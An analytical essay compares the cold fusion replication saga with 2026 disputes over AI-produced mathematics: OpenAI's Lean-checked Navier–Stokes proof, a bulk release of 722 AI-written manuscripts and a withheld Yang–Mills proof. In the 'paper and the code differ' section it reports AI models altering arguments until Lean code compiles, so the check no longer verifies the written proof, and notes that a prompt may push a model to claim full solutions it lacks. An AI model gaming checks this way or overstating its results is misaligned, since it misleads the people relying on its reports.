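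Lewenstein (1995) argues in *From Fax to Facts* that scientists used many media at once and that these media affected one another, contrary to the usual picture of science news passing from the laboratory to the journal and then to the press. In 1997 he told Boczkowski, in *Entendiendo el entramado de procesos comunicacionales*, that researchers got their information from television while also exchanging faxes and e-mails. The additional media brought more reports but no better way to judge them. Lewenstein also suggested that people began to understand the cold fusion controversy only when some of these media dropped out.

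The early information from Utah left out details such as the correct electrolyte, and Caltech used the wrong one in its first cells. Messinger and colleagues add that later technical details from Utah came in private letters, press statements and talks, usually too late for the first replication attempts.

The press also distorted the count of results. Goodstein recalls that scientists who seemed to succeed held press conferences, while those who failed generally let the matter drop. If 100 laboratories test a false claim and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, about five will announce success. Newspaper readers who hear only from those five will think the claim is well supported, even though a true effect that appeared in half of all attempts would have produced about 50 successes. There were exceptions. Harsh Mathur, then a graduate student at Yale, recalls in Shinkman's *Researchers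 claimed they built a breakthrough superconductor* that Yale's failure to reproduce the effect made news around the world.

The early internet widened the audience more than it improved the discussion. Lewenstein's 1995 study of electronic bulletin boards, *Do Public Electronic Bulletin Boards Help Create Scientific Knowledge?*, found that only about half of the messages contained what he called big ideas. Half of those, or roughly one message in four, concerned technical matters. Lewenstein told Boczkowski that a dentist in Alabama could now follow and discuss frontier physics in detail.

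Preprints and social media have since replaced the fax machine, with mixed effects. *Understanding the Use of e-Prints on Reddit and 4chan's Politically Incorrect Board* (2021) compared preprints with the online discussions that linked to them and found little similarity in content (an average score below 0.32). Low similarity is weak evidence of error, since lay readers use different words. But when the researchers read the discussions, they found people twisting preprints to suit their views, as well as enthusiasts working together to debunk pseudoscientific ones.

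For LK-99, *Perception and argumentation in the LK-99 superconductivity controversy* analysed 797 YouTube videos, 71,096 comments and 1,329 news articles from 2023 and 2024. The articles and videos were mostly positive in tone, and the comments were consistently less positive. Tone is a poor measure of accuracy, but the finding is evidence against the idea that journalists restrained an excitable public. In New York magazine's *The Floating Speck That Promised to Change the World* (2023), the chemist Leslie Schoop complained about influencers but mostly blamed the Korean team for a preprint title that announced the first room-temperature superconductor at normal pressure.

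### The costs of speed

Hasty confirmations can influence budgets before anyone has checked them. When Scaramuzzi's group near Rome saw bursts of neutrons, the state agency that employed him had gone four months without funding and was borrowing money to pay its staff. Its head arranged a press conference, and within days the Italian parliament had approved the agency's funding. Scaramuzzi, who Goodstein believed had complete integrity, got a promotion he had long been denied because he refused to join a political party. The agency's budget and prestige now depended on cold fusion, so it could hardly tell him to stop.

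The state of Utah paid for a National Cold Fusion Institute, which opened in August 1989 and closed in June 1991, by which time Pons and Fleischmann had both left Utah. The Energy Department panel estimated that American tests cost 30 million dollars, not counting the research that laboratory staff put aside. Magnesium diboride also drew researchers away from other work at short notice, but they had a new superconductor to study afterwards.

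Reputations suffered too. OPERA's two leaders resigned, although their experiment had found its own mistake. In cold fusion, the damage extended to people who had made no claims in 1989. By 1993, Goodstein writes, refereed journals almost never published papers on the subject, and researchers in the field avoided criticising one another for fear of helping their opponents. When Scaramuzzi presented the new results to physicists in Rome that December, they listened politely and felt sorry for him. Labinger and Weininger also describe a deadlock, in which later experimenters tried to answer the old objections but hardly anyone outside the field examined their work. Rejecting a claim quickly saves time, but a community that also shuns the people involved loses its best means of finding out whether it was wrong.

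### Did the 1989 verdict come too soon?

Messinger and colleagues, some of whom work on cold fusion, describe their history as both incomplete and biased. They argue that most of the experiments between March and October 1989 did not deserve to be called replications, because the experimenters had no full protocol. They cite the electrochemist Michael McKubre, who knew of only one exact engineering copy of the original experiment, by a French group led by Georges Lonchampt in 1996. That group reported excess heat of up to 5% below 70 °C, about 10% between 70 and 99 °C, and up to 150% at boiling point. The group expected its largest errors in the same temperature range as the largest excess, but estimated them at no more than 1% of the input power.

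Peter Hagelstein of MIT, who had early contact with Fleischmann, reportedly recalled that Fleischmann and Pons had said in 1989 that only 10 to 20% of their palladium rods produced heat. If so, one failed rod would be very weak evidence against the claim. Fifty independent failures would still divide the odds that the claim was true by about 200 if one rod in ten worked, and by about 70,000 if one in five did. Caltech ran about 50 experiments, but not all of them were independent tests of the heat, and a gap in the instructions could have spoiled many at once. The original paper reported nine positive results out of nine, which counts against such a low success rate.

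Their other argument is about the harm of being wrong. The philosopher Heather Douglas holds that when one of two possible mistakes would do more harm, scientists should demand stronger evidence before risking it. An emergency department, for instance, accepts many false alarms to avoid sending a heart attack patient home. Wrongly rejecting a cheap, clean source of energy would do great harm, so Messinger and colleagues think the Energy Department's panel should have looked for convincing evidence that cold fusion was not real, instead of convincing evidence that it was.

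In an essay, Huw Price argued that scientists reason in a circle about cold fusion, ignoring new results because they regard the field as pseudoscience and regarding it as pseudoscience because of the failures in 1989. *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015) gives the usual reply, that the failed replications and the theoretical objections together justify dismissing cold fusion. Price has a point about results that nobody reads. But the theoretical objections do not depend on the field's reputation, and one of his examples was an Italian engineer who would not let others take his device apart.

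The potential loss from wrongly dismissing a claim is a good reason to keep funding tests, but it does not make the claim more likely to be true. If a new energy source were worth a trillion dollars and had one chance in 100,000 of being real, ten million dollars of research would be a fair bet, even though the researchers could expect to find nothing. The 1989 panel came close to this position when it supported modest funding for well-designed experiments. Proponents complain that little money followed a similar recommendation in 2004, and that complaint seems justified.

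By May 1989, physicists had good reason to reject the claim of fusion, because Fleischmann and Pons had reported neutrons and several groups with far better detectors had found none. The evidence against unexplained heat was weaker then, because fewer groups had measured it well and the published method was incomplete. The Google-funded retest, published 30 years later, is a better reason to reject the heat claim than anything presented at the Baltimore meeting.

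## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, September 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluids that had been open for about 90 years. It published a long proof in English and another in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Outsiders could run that check themselves, much as laboratories in 2001 could test the claim that magnesium diboride was a superconductor by buying some and cooling it. Within two weeks, specialists had broadly accepted the result, though they said they had learned little from it.

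### Can a smooth flow break down?

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, which they treat as continuous instead of tracking its molecules. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*, with ∇ · *u* = 0.

Here *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* the pressure, *ν* the viscosity and *f* any outside force, such as stirring. The term (*u* · ∇)*u* describes how the fluid carries its own motion along, which can concentrate that motion into smaller, faster swirls. The viscosity term describes friction, which smooths the motion out.

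The problem is whether friction always prevents a flow that starts smoothly from reaching infinite speed at some point within a finite time. Mathematicians call such an event a singularity or blow-up. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that a smooth flow stays smooth for at least a short time, and that a rougher kind of solution lasts for ever, according to Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*. He could not show that the smooth kind lasts too. Real water cannot move infinitely fast, so a blow-up would be a failure of the equations rather than a physical event.

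In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. A proof of any one of four statements would solve it:

| Statement | Where the fluid is | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of space | None | Smooth flows always stay smooth |
| B | A box that repeats in every direction | None | Smooth flows always stay smooth |
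| C | All of space | Smooth | A smooth flow can break down |
| D | A box that repeats in every direction | Smooth | A smooth flow can break down |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove statements C and D of the problem, which say that smooth solutions can break down when an outside force is allowed. The proof does not settle whether they can break down without an outside force, so statements A and B, which say they cannot, could still be true.

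The force has to be smooth because the problem would otherwise be trivial. Anyone could write down an incompressible flow that speeds up without limit, put it into the equation and calculate the force that would produce it, but that force would normally become infinite too. The hard part is finding a flow in which the equation's other terms grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth.

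The fluid in OpenAI's proof starts at rest, and the force creates a vortex that spirals inward and stretches "like spaghetti". The fluid's energy can stay finite because energy depends on volume as well as speed. For example, if the fast region shrinks to a thousandth of its volume while its speed rises tenfold, its energy falls to a tenth.

Statement C also requires that no other flow with the same initial velocity and force stays smooth with bounded energy, so the paper needs a separate argument that the solution is unique.

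### How OpenAI found the proof

The figures on how the proof was produced come from OpenAI. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They had been training an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the company's newest public model, and they set it to work on all the open Millennium problems. The system consisted of many copies of the model, or agents, that could run code, read a stored version of the internet and message one another. Some groups of agents worked on A and B, others on C and D.

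Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and used its coding tool, Codex, to pass useful ideas between groups. People therefore guided the search, although the agents produced the mathematics.

The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. It reached a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model writes. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity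 learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimated the cost at 6 to 10 million dollars, based on OpenAI's public prices, and reported that the English paper is 166 pages long.

Few organisations could afford to repeat this search, but a finished proof can be checked without repeating it. To verify cold fusion, by contrast, other laboratories had to reproduce the effect.

### How Lean checks a proof

Leonardo de Moura began developing Lean in 2013, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) recounts. A Lean theorem has two parts, a statement and a proof. For example, this theorem states that the sum of two even numbers is even:

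```
theorem even_sum (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement that if two natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) are each twice some whole number, then their sum is too. The rest is the proof. It labels the two halves *k* and *m*, and uses *k* + *m* as half of the sum. The command `omega` then proves that 2*k* + 2*m* equals 2(*k* + *m*).

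Commands such as `omega` are complicated programs and may contain bugs, so Lean uses a much smaller program, the proof checker, to test each step of the detailed proofs they construct. A reader has to trust the proof checker, but not `omega` or the AI that wrote the code.

The reader also needs to know which axioms, or unproved assumptions, the proof uses. Otherwise somebody could simply add the desired theorem as an axiom. The command `#print axioms` lists them. uda-lab's *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, a separate project that formalised Leray's rougher solutions, reports only Lean's three standard axioms:

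- Two statements that imply each other count as equal.
- It is possible to choose an element from any non-empty collection.
- Objects that a definition treats as equivalent can be merged into one.

The list would also reveal `sorry`, a placeholder that lets an unfinished proof compile.

If the even-number theorem compiles with only these axioms, it holds for every pair of even numbers. In the odds calculation, a false theorem has almost no chance of passing, so a single successful check is overwhelming evidence, but only for the statement as written in Lean.

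### How a wrong statement can pass

Suppose somebody wants to formalise the false claim that every number below zero equals 17, and writes:

```
theorem seventeen (a : Nat) (h : a < 0) : a = 17 := by omega
```

This compiles. No natural number (`Nat`) is below zero, so the theorem is true because it applies to nothing. The mistake is a single word in the statement, and a proof checker can't test whether a statement matches its intended meaning.

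*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a subtler example. A text defines *n* as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. No such number exists, since every natural number *m* equals *m* + 0. But Lean's usual function for the smallest element of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so the code silently takes *n* to be 0 and proves theorems about it.

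Such errors also occur in large projects. In spring 2026 Meta said that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Meta claimed that 56% of the target statements in one book were done, but Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who checked that book and could not find a single statement without a fatal error.

Specialists could therefore accept OpenAI's result without reading the proof, but they had to read the final theorem and the definitions it depends on, and confirm that "smooth", "force" and "bounded energy" mean what they mean in the official problem. According to OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the description of its public code, the theorems are statements C and D for every positive viscosity. The code includes files for Comparator, a tool for checking that a proof establishes exactly the statement in a separate file. This makes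 it much harder to hide a change to the statement, but somebody still has to read the file containing it.

### The first two weeks

When OpenAI presented its result to reporters on 8 September, it released nothing that others could check. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, contrasted this with the work of two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, who had just posted related results with Lean code. They had held back a further result, on a modified version of the Navier–Stokes equations, because they had not finished checking it in Lean.

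OpenAI soon released the paper and the code, which anyone could download and check with two commands. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported on the first day that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence, but included the caveat "if the result holds up to further scrutiny". That caution was sensible, since outsiders had had at most a few hours to compare the Lean statement with the official problem statement.

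By 22 September most of the doubt had gone. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the code had compiled as expected and that "the community seems to have the consensus that it is correct". Specialists had accepted the result within 14 days, and they relied mainly on the Lean check rather than on reading the 166 pages. Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture took more than three years to be accepted.

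The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* suggested that a flow driven by an outside force might not meet the official terms, and that OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize was a sign of doubt. The objection about the force fails because C and D explicitly allow one. The decision about the prize is weak evidence of doubt at best, because the institute's rules would have required publication and a long wait anyway.

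### A correct proof that taught little

Gómez-Serrano also told NPR that the paper "is not written for humans". It did not explain which parts were important, which were routine, or how one idea led to another. James Maynard of Oxford said that extracting any human understanding from it had been very difficult. Buckmaster called it terribly written, but admitted that his own papers with Alpöge, which also relied heavily on AI, were not well written either.

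On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the primary goal of "conceptual understanding and insight", and that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy a source of new ideas. Maynard, who signed it, said the episode could have shown how well people and AI work together, but had become a "scrappy, messy battle". OpenAI responded on 21 September by setting up an advisory group of mathematicians.

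The medallists' complaint is strongest for a problem like this one. Engineers already used the equations successfully, and few needed to know whether an elaborate artificial force could make solutions blow up. Mathematicians wanted to know how that could happen, hoping this would give them new tools for describing turbulence. But the answer alone is still useful, because nobody now has to spend years trying to prove that a smooth force can never cause a blow-up. Gómez-Serrano thought the proof might still advance the field after serious rewriting.

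### The paper and the code differ

On 6 October Bastounis and colleagues, led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge, reported that OpenAI's Lean code does not follow its English paper. They manually compared the statements and arguments of two results in the paper with those of the closest theorems in a fixed version of the code. They also asked GPT-6 Astra about the same passages, and it found the same differences. This adds little evidence, because they had told the model in their questions that they suspected a mistranslation.

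Their simpler example is Lemma 8.6, which bounds the solution of an equation with a given function *F* on one side. Controlling *m* derivatives of the solution takes *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* in the paper and *m* + 5 in the Lean theorem.

The bounds differ because the proofs add up waves differently. Both break *F* into waves of different frequencies *k*. Taking *m* derivatives multiplies a wave by up to *k*^*m*, and solving the equation can multiply it by one more factor of *k*. If *F* has *m* + 4 derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/*k*^(*m*+4), so each contributes at most about 1/*k*³. In two dimensions there are roughly *k* waves with frequencies near *k*, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/*k*², which is finite. The Lean proof uses an extra derivative to reduce each contribution to 1/*k*⁴. On this reasoning both bounds are sound, but the Lean theorem is weaker and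 does not verify the paper's theorem.

The other example comes from the argument that the solution is unique. The paper supposes that there are two solutions and shows that the difference between their velocities is zero, which requires a limit on the effect of pressure. The paper's limit depends on how large the velocity difference is within a certain region, while the one in the Lean proof also depends on how steeply the difference varies. To establish its limit, the paper cites a published theorem about the Riesz transform, a standard operation on functions, while the Lean proof needs only a simpler property of the same operation.

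Bastounis and colleagues explain how such differences arise. An AI told to produce Lean code that compiles will keep changing its attempt until it succeeds, and nothing requires it to keep the original argument. They demonstrated this by giving GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true fact, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0 instead of the correct value, 1. The model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. Anyone who took the successful compile as approval of the original proof would have been misled.

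The study also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible mathematical text, whether a faithful translation exists. This is a reason for caution about fully automatic translation, but specialists can still compare one paper with one program. Two examples are too few to establish how much of the 166 pages differs from the code. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. They conclude that it needs the same review as any other paper, because the Lean check supports the theorem but not the written argument. OpenAI had described the code as a formalisation of the paper's results, which is fair for the main theorems but misleading for the steps between them.

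By early November Hansen thought the Lean code did contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI replied that its models might have found two different proofs. If so, the mathematicians who had spent two months trying to follow the paper were studying an argument that no computer had checked. At the Royal Society in London on 29 October, the Lean expert Kevin Buzzard said AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

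The result was nevertheless in a much stronger position than OpenAI's next claim about a Millennium problem. On 26 October the company said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Outsiders could not test the claim, just as critics could not analyse the extreme-pressure hydride claim until its raw data were released.

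### Where the ideas came from

The Lean check could not resolve a dispute over credit that began before OpenAI's announcement, because a proof checker accepts the same code regardless of who thought of it. The general approach came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had realised that the outside force, a part of the equations that others often overlooked, might be enough to make solutions blow up. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on their approach for about a year with the help of AI models, including OpenAI's. According to Scientific American, they proved on 15 August that solutions of the Euler equations with a smooth outside force can blow up.

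Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and then pursued the same route to Navier–Stokes. He and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, and he asked whether that material had helped OpenAI's model. He told NPR there was "so much circumstantial evidence" that OpenAI knew more than it admitted, but he had also written that he did not know whether it had used their data. He also alleged that OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck had wanted Alpöge removed from authorship because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Buckmaster said that when he threatened to make their discussions public, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?"

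Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". At OpenAI's press briefing he said, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof" (Howlett, 2026, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. After finishing its own proof, OpenAI contacted the pair because it believed they had also solved Navier–Stokes, and offered a joint announcement that would recognise their priority. It has since acknowledged their priority on the Euler equations with an outside force, while its own Euler result is for a fluid without one.

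The two sides agree on some important facts. OpenAI admits that it started because of a rumour, which it later realised was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It also says that anonymised data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it "cannot rule out" the possibility.

The similarity between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems. Howlett reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed an approach similar to the pair's, but Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed that approach in earlier work, and the agents could read stored web pages. Statements C and D of the official problem also mention a smooth force. The timing is better evidence that the rumour influenced OpenAI's choice of problems, but it does not establish that anyone passed on details of an unpublished proof. Settling the question would require OpenAI's training data, prompts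 and message logs. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair its prompts, but prompts alone would not show what the model had learned in training.

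## OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts, October 2026

On 6 October 2026, four weeks after the Navier–Stokes proof, which was a single long paper, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts. The same unreleased model had written most of them. A specialist could check any one manuscript in the usual way, but nobody could check more than a few.

### What OpenAI published

OpenAI had tested the model on about 4,000 mathematical problems. It sorted the resulting manuscripts into 372 families, each of which could include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

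Several of the results would have made a person famous. One manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a fast algorithm can approximate the answers to certain hard problems. Another reduces the number of steps needed to multiply two very large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers from roughly *n*^2.37 to *n*^2.25. For *n* = 10,000, the smaller exponent alone would cut the work to about a third. But such formulas leave out a constant factor that can be enormous, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* quotes a summary that calls the method not yet practical. Other manuscripts reported advances related to three of the five unsolved Millennium problems, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, but none fully solved any of them.

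OpenAI released the manuscripts with Lean versions of many proofs, summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families, and the approximate number of problems attempted. It did not release the model, its name, the prompts or the problems the model failed to solve. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wanted OpenAI to publish the failures too, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

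The failures would help outsiders estimate how often the model produces a convincing but wrong proof. Mowshowitz quotes an instruction from the prompt that even if a problem was open, "the intention is that you should resolve it". This may encourage a model to present a full solution when it has none. If the model did so for 1% of the problems it could not solve, and OpenAI noticed none of the mistakes, about 36 of the 372 families would be wrong, or nearly a tenth.

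Sutherland also said that people should treat claims about single prompts as unverified until others can run the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Mathematicians can check a proof without the model, but not how easily the model found it. Several told Scientific American that some questions were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that the model had probably posed them itself. If so, not all of the 4,000 problems were set in advance, though the proofs could still be correct.

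### The advisory group and its recommendations

OpenAI received outside advice on how to publish the manuscripts. In September it approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, they instead formed an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer and the physicist Edward Witten. They are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026) wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that they had signed nothing limiting their public statements, apart from ordinary confidentiality requirements.

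The group asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on 29 September, opens by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. The group knew that companies were doing this anyway, so it also advised them on how to release the results. OpenAI followed some of the advice:

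| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Publish the model's name, the prompts, and the time and cost for each result | Gave average computing use; withheld the name and prompts |
| Summarise the reasoning behind each result | Published summaries for 10 of the 372 families |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, which keeps earlier versions public |
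| Formalise proofs where possible | Released Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave the approximate total attempted |

Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, wrote in *Slopocalypse* that OpenAI had completely ignored AGMAI's recommendations. That is an exaggeration, but OpenAI did leave out much of what outsiders would need to judge the model. Woit also criticised AGMAI for leaving mathematicians to decide whether OpenAI had followed its advice. Engadget reported that AGMAI had confirmed the results, but IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that AGMAI had not endorsed them.

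### One sign error in three papers

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, less than 24 hours after publishing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. One of the three concerned a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which is a Millennium Prize problem.

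A wrong sign can ruin a proof by making two quantities add up when they should cancel, as when 5 − 5 becomes 5 + 5. The two dependent papers could fail without containing any mistakes of their own, because they relied on a construction that did not work.

Suppose each paper has a 5% chance of containing a fatal error of its own. Three unrelated papers would all fail about once in 8,000 cases, but if two of them depend on the third, all three fail at least once in 20. The last paper in a chain of five, each depending on the one before, has a 77% chance of being sound. Readers should start with the papers that others depend on. A small sample may also misrepresent the whole collection, because errors come in clusters.

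OpenAI said its own audit found the error, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae credits outside experts. If OpenAI is right, delaying publication by a day could have prevented the withdrawals. A Lean check would also have caught the error, but Mowshowitz notes that these papers had no Lean proofs.

OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts within days. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer assumptions and an updated citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In total, OpenAI had withdrawn or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. This is a poor estimate of the error rate because nobody knows how many of the manuscripts had been read closely by then. At the end of November, Infobae still reported three withdrawals.

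### How long the papers would take to read

If the 42% figure for main results applies to the whole collection, about 300 of the remaining 719 manuscripts have Lean proofs and about 419 need human readers. But according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, about a third of the results came with formal proofs, which would leave about 480 for human readers. An OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch that about half lacked full verification, which would leave about 360.

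The time needed depends on the paper and the reader. The table shows results for 20 hours per paper, enough for a short argument in a familiar area, and for 200 hours, enough for a long and badly written one. A full-time year is 1,600 hours. The last column is based on each mathematician spending one day a week on the work for 44 weeks.

| Time per paper | Total for 419 papers | Full-time years | Mathematicians needed to finish in a year |
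|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 8,380 hours | 5 | 24 |
| 200 hours | 83,800 hours | 52 | 238 |

Mathematicians as a whole could find the time to check the papers, but most could not judge one outside their own field. More than 8,000 people had signed a statement criticising OpenAI's handling of the Navier–Stokes result, and if they divided the papers among themselves, even the higher total would come to about ten hours each.

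Kevin Buzzard, the Lean expert, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory and told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant and only one had a Lean proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the abstracts overwhelming. If ten people in a field could each spend a day a week refereeing, 30 papers would take them about two months at 20 hours per paper, or nearly a year and a half at 200 hours. They would probably read the famous results first and might never get to the others, just as few biologists bothered to repeat the arsenic experiment.

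AI may shorten the work. In September, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, producing about 13 million lines of code. By 9 November, the company said it could do the same job in 30 hours. News came the next day of a formal check of Harald Helfgott's 2013 proof, more than 500 pages long, that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The start-up Axiom Math also formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages, and said it had found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

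If similar systems formalised the 419 papers, people would still have to compare each Lean statement with the problem it was meant to solve. At two hours per result, checking all 719 would take about 1,440 hours, which is less than a year of full-time work for one person. But as with Navier–Stokes, specialists might know that a theorem was true without understanding why, and the code might not follow the written paper.

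### The dispute over bulk release

OpenAI had reason to publish quickly. On 21 September, it announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, but it did not list them. Mathematicians complained that they could not check the claim, and some may have been working on problems the model had already solved. The advisory group (AGMAI) wanted companies to release significant results as soon as possible. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data, warned that some might be wrong, and promised to fund workshops on them.

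Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. This seems the better plan, because it would have kept the three faulty papers out of the first batch and given readers about 300 results that needed much less checking. OpenAI could have published the rest separately, marked as unverified.

The Association for Human Mathematics objected more broadly. AHM (2026) said that mathematicians had not asked for the work, called the release "a demonstration of power", and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The complaint has no bearing on whether the proofs are correct, but it has some force because checking a result can take much more human time than producing it. The model needed about three hours of computing for an average result, and a human reader might need weeks to check one.

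Some mathematicians found the manuscripts hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Melissa Lee of Monash University reports in *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) that a senior colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". However, Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited other authors better than before.

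Lee also asked ChatGPT about one of the best-known results and got the reply that it was a serious hallucination. This is very weak evidence against the result, because a chatbot's general opinion doesn't give other people a faulty step to check.

Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, perhaps serious ones. Mowshowitz was more confident, arguing that many mathematicians would love to find a mistake, so they would already have found more if there were many. This argument was weak a few days after publication, because hardly anyone had had time to read a whole paper. It is somewhat stronger if there had still been only three withdrawals by the end of November, but there was so much to read that many papers had probably still not had a careful reader.

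### Kakeya and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October OpenAI announced solutions to three more long-standing problems. One was the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns sets that contain a needle of fixed length pointing in every direction. Such a set can have zero area on a flat surface, but the conjecture states that it must still have the same dimension as the space around it, which is two for a flat surface. Mathematicians had already proved the conjecture in up to three dimensions. OpenAI had claimed the four-dimensional case on 6 October and now claimed a proof in every dimension.

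OpenAI also claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the version of *k*-SAT in which each condition involves three true-or-false values. It states that, for some number *c* above 1, any algorithm needs at least about *c*^*n* steps in the hardest cases, where *n* is the number of values to choose. If the hypothesis is false, then for any *c* above 1, however close to 1, some algorithm needs at most about *c*^*n* steps. With 1,000 values, trying every combination takes 2^1,000 steps, a number with 302 digits, while 1.01^1,000 is about 21,000. An algorithm could still be slow in practice, because *c*^*n* is multiplied by a constant that may be large.

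A disproof would not show that P equals NP, because a number of steps can grow more slowly than every *c*^*n* and still grow faster than any fixed power of *n*. But researchers had long assumed the hypothesis was true, so they had reason to check the disproof especially carefully. OpenAI released the model's output for both problems, so specialists could start reading at once.

### The withheld Yang–Mills proof

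OpenAI handled its third result, on Yang–Mills theory, very differently. Physicists use this theory to describe every fundamental force except gravity. The Millennium problem requires a proof that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object, without approximations, and that it has a mass gap, meaning its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI claimed to have proved only existence.

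*Secret Unified Physics Slop*, another of Woit's posts, quotes OpenAI's dates of 9 September, when the model produced a written proof, and 16 October, when OpenAI finished the Lean version. OpenAI then gave the material to the physicists David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov, who would decide when to release it. They wanted to be convinced that the 1,147-page proof was correct before distributing it.

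| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI or the committee released | What outsiders could test |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | An announcement | Nothing |
| 10 November | About a million lines of Lean and an assessment | Whether the code compiles and what its theorem states |
| About a month after the announcement | The 1,147-page manuscript and further assessments | The written argument |

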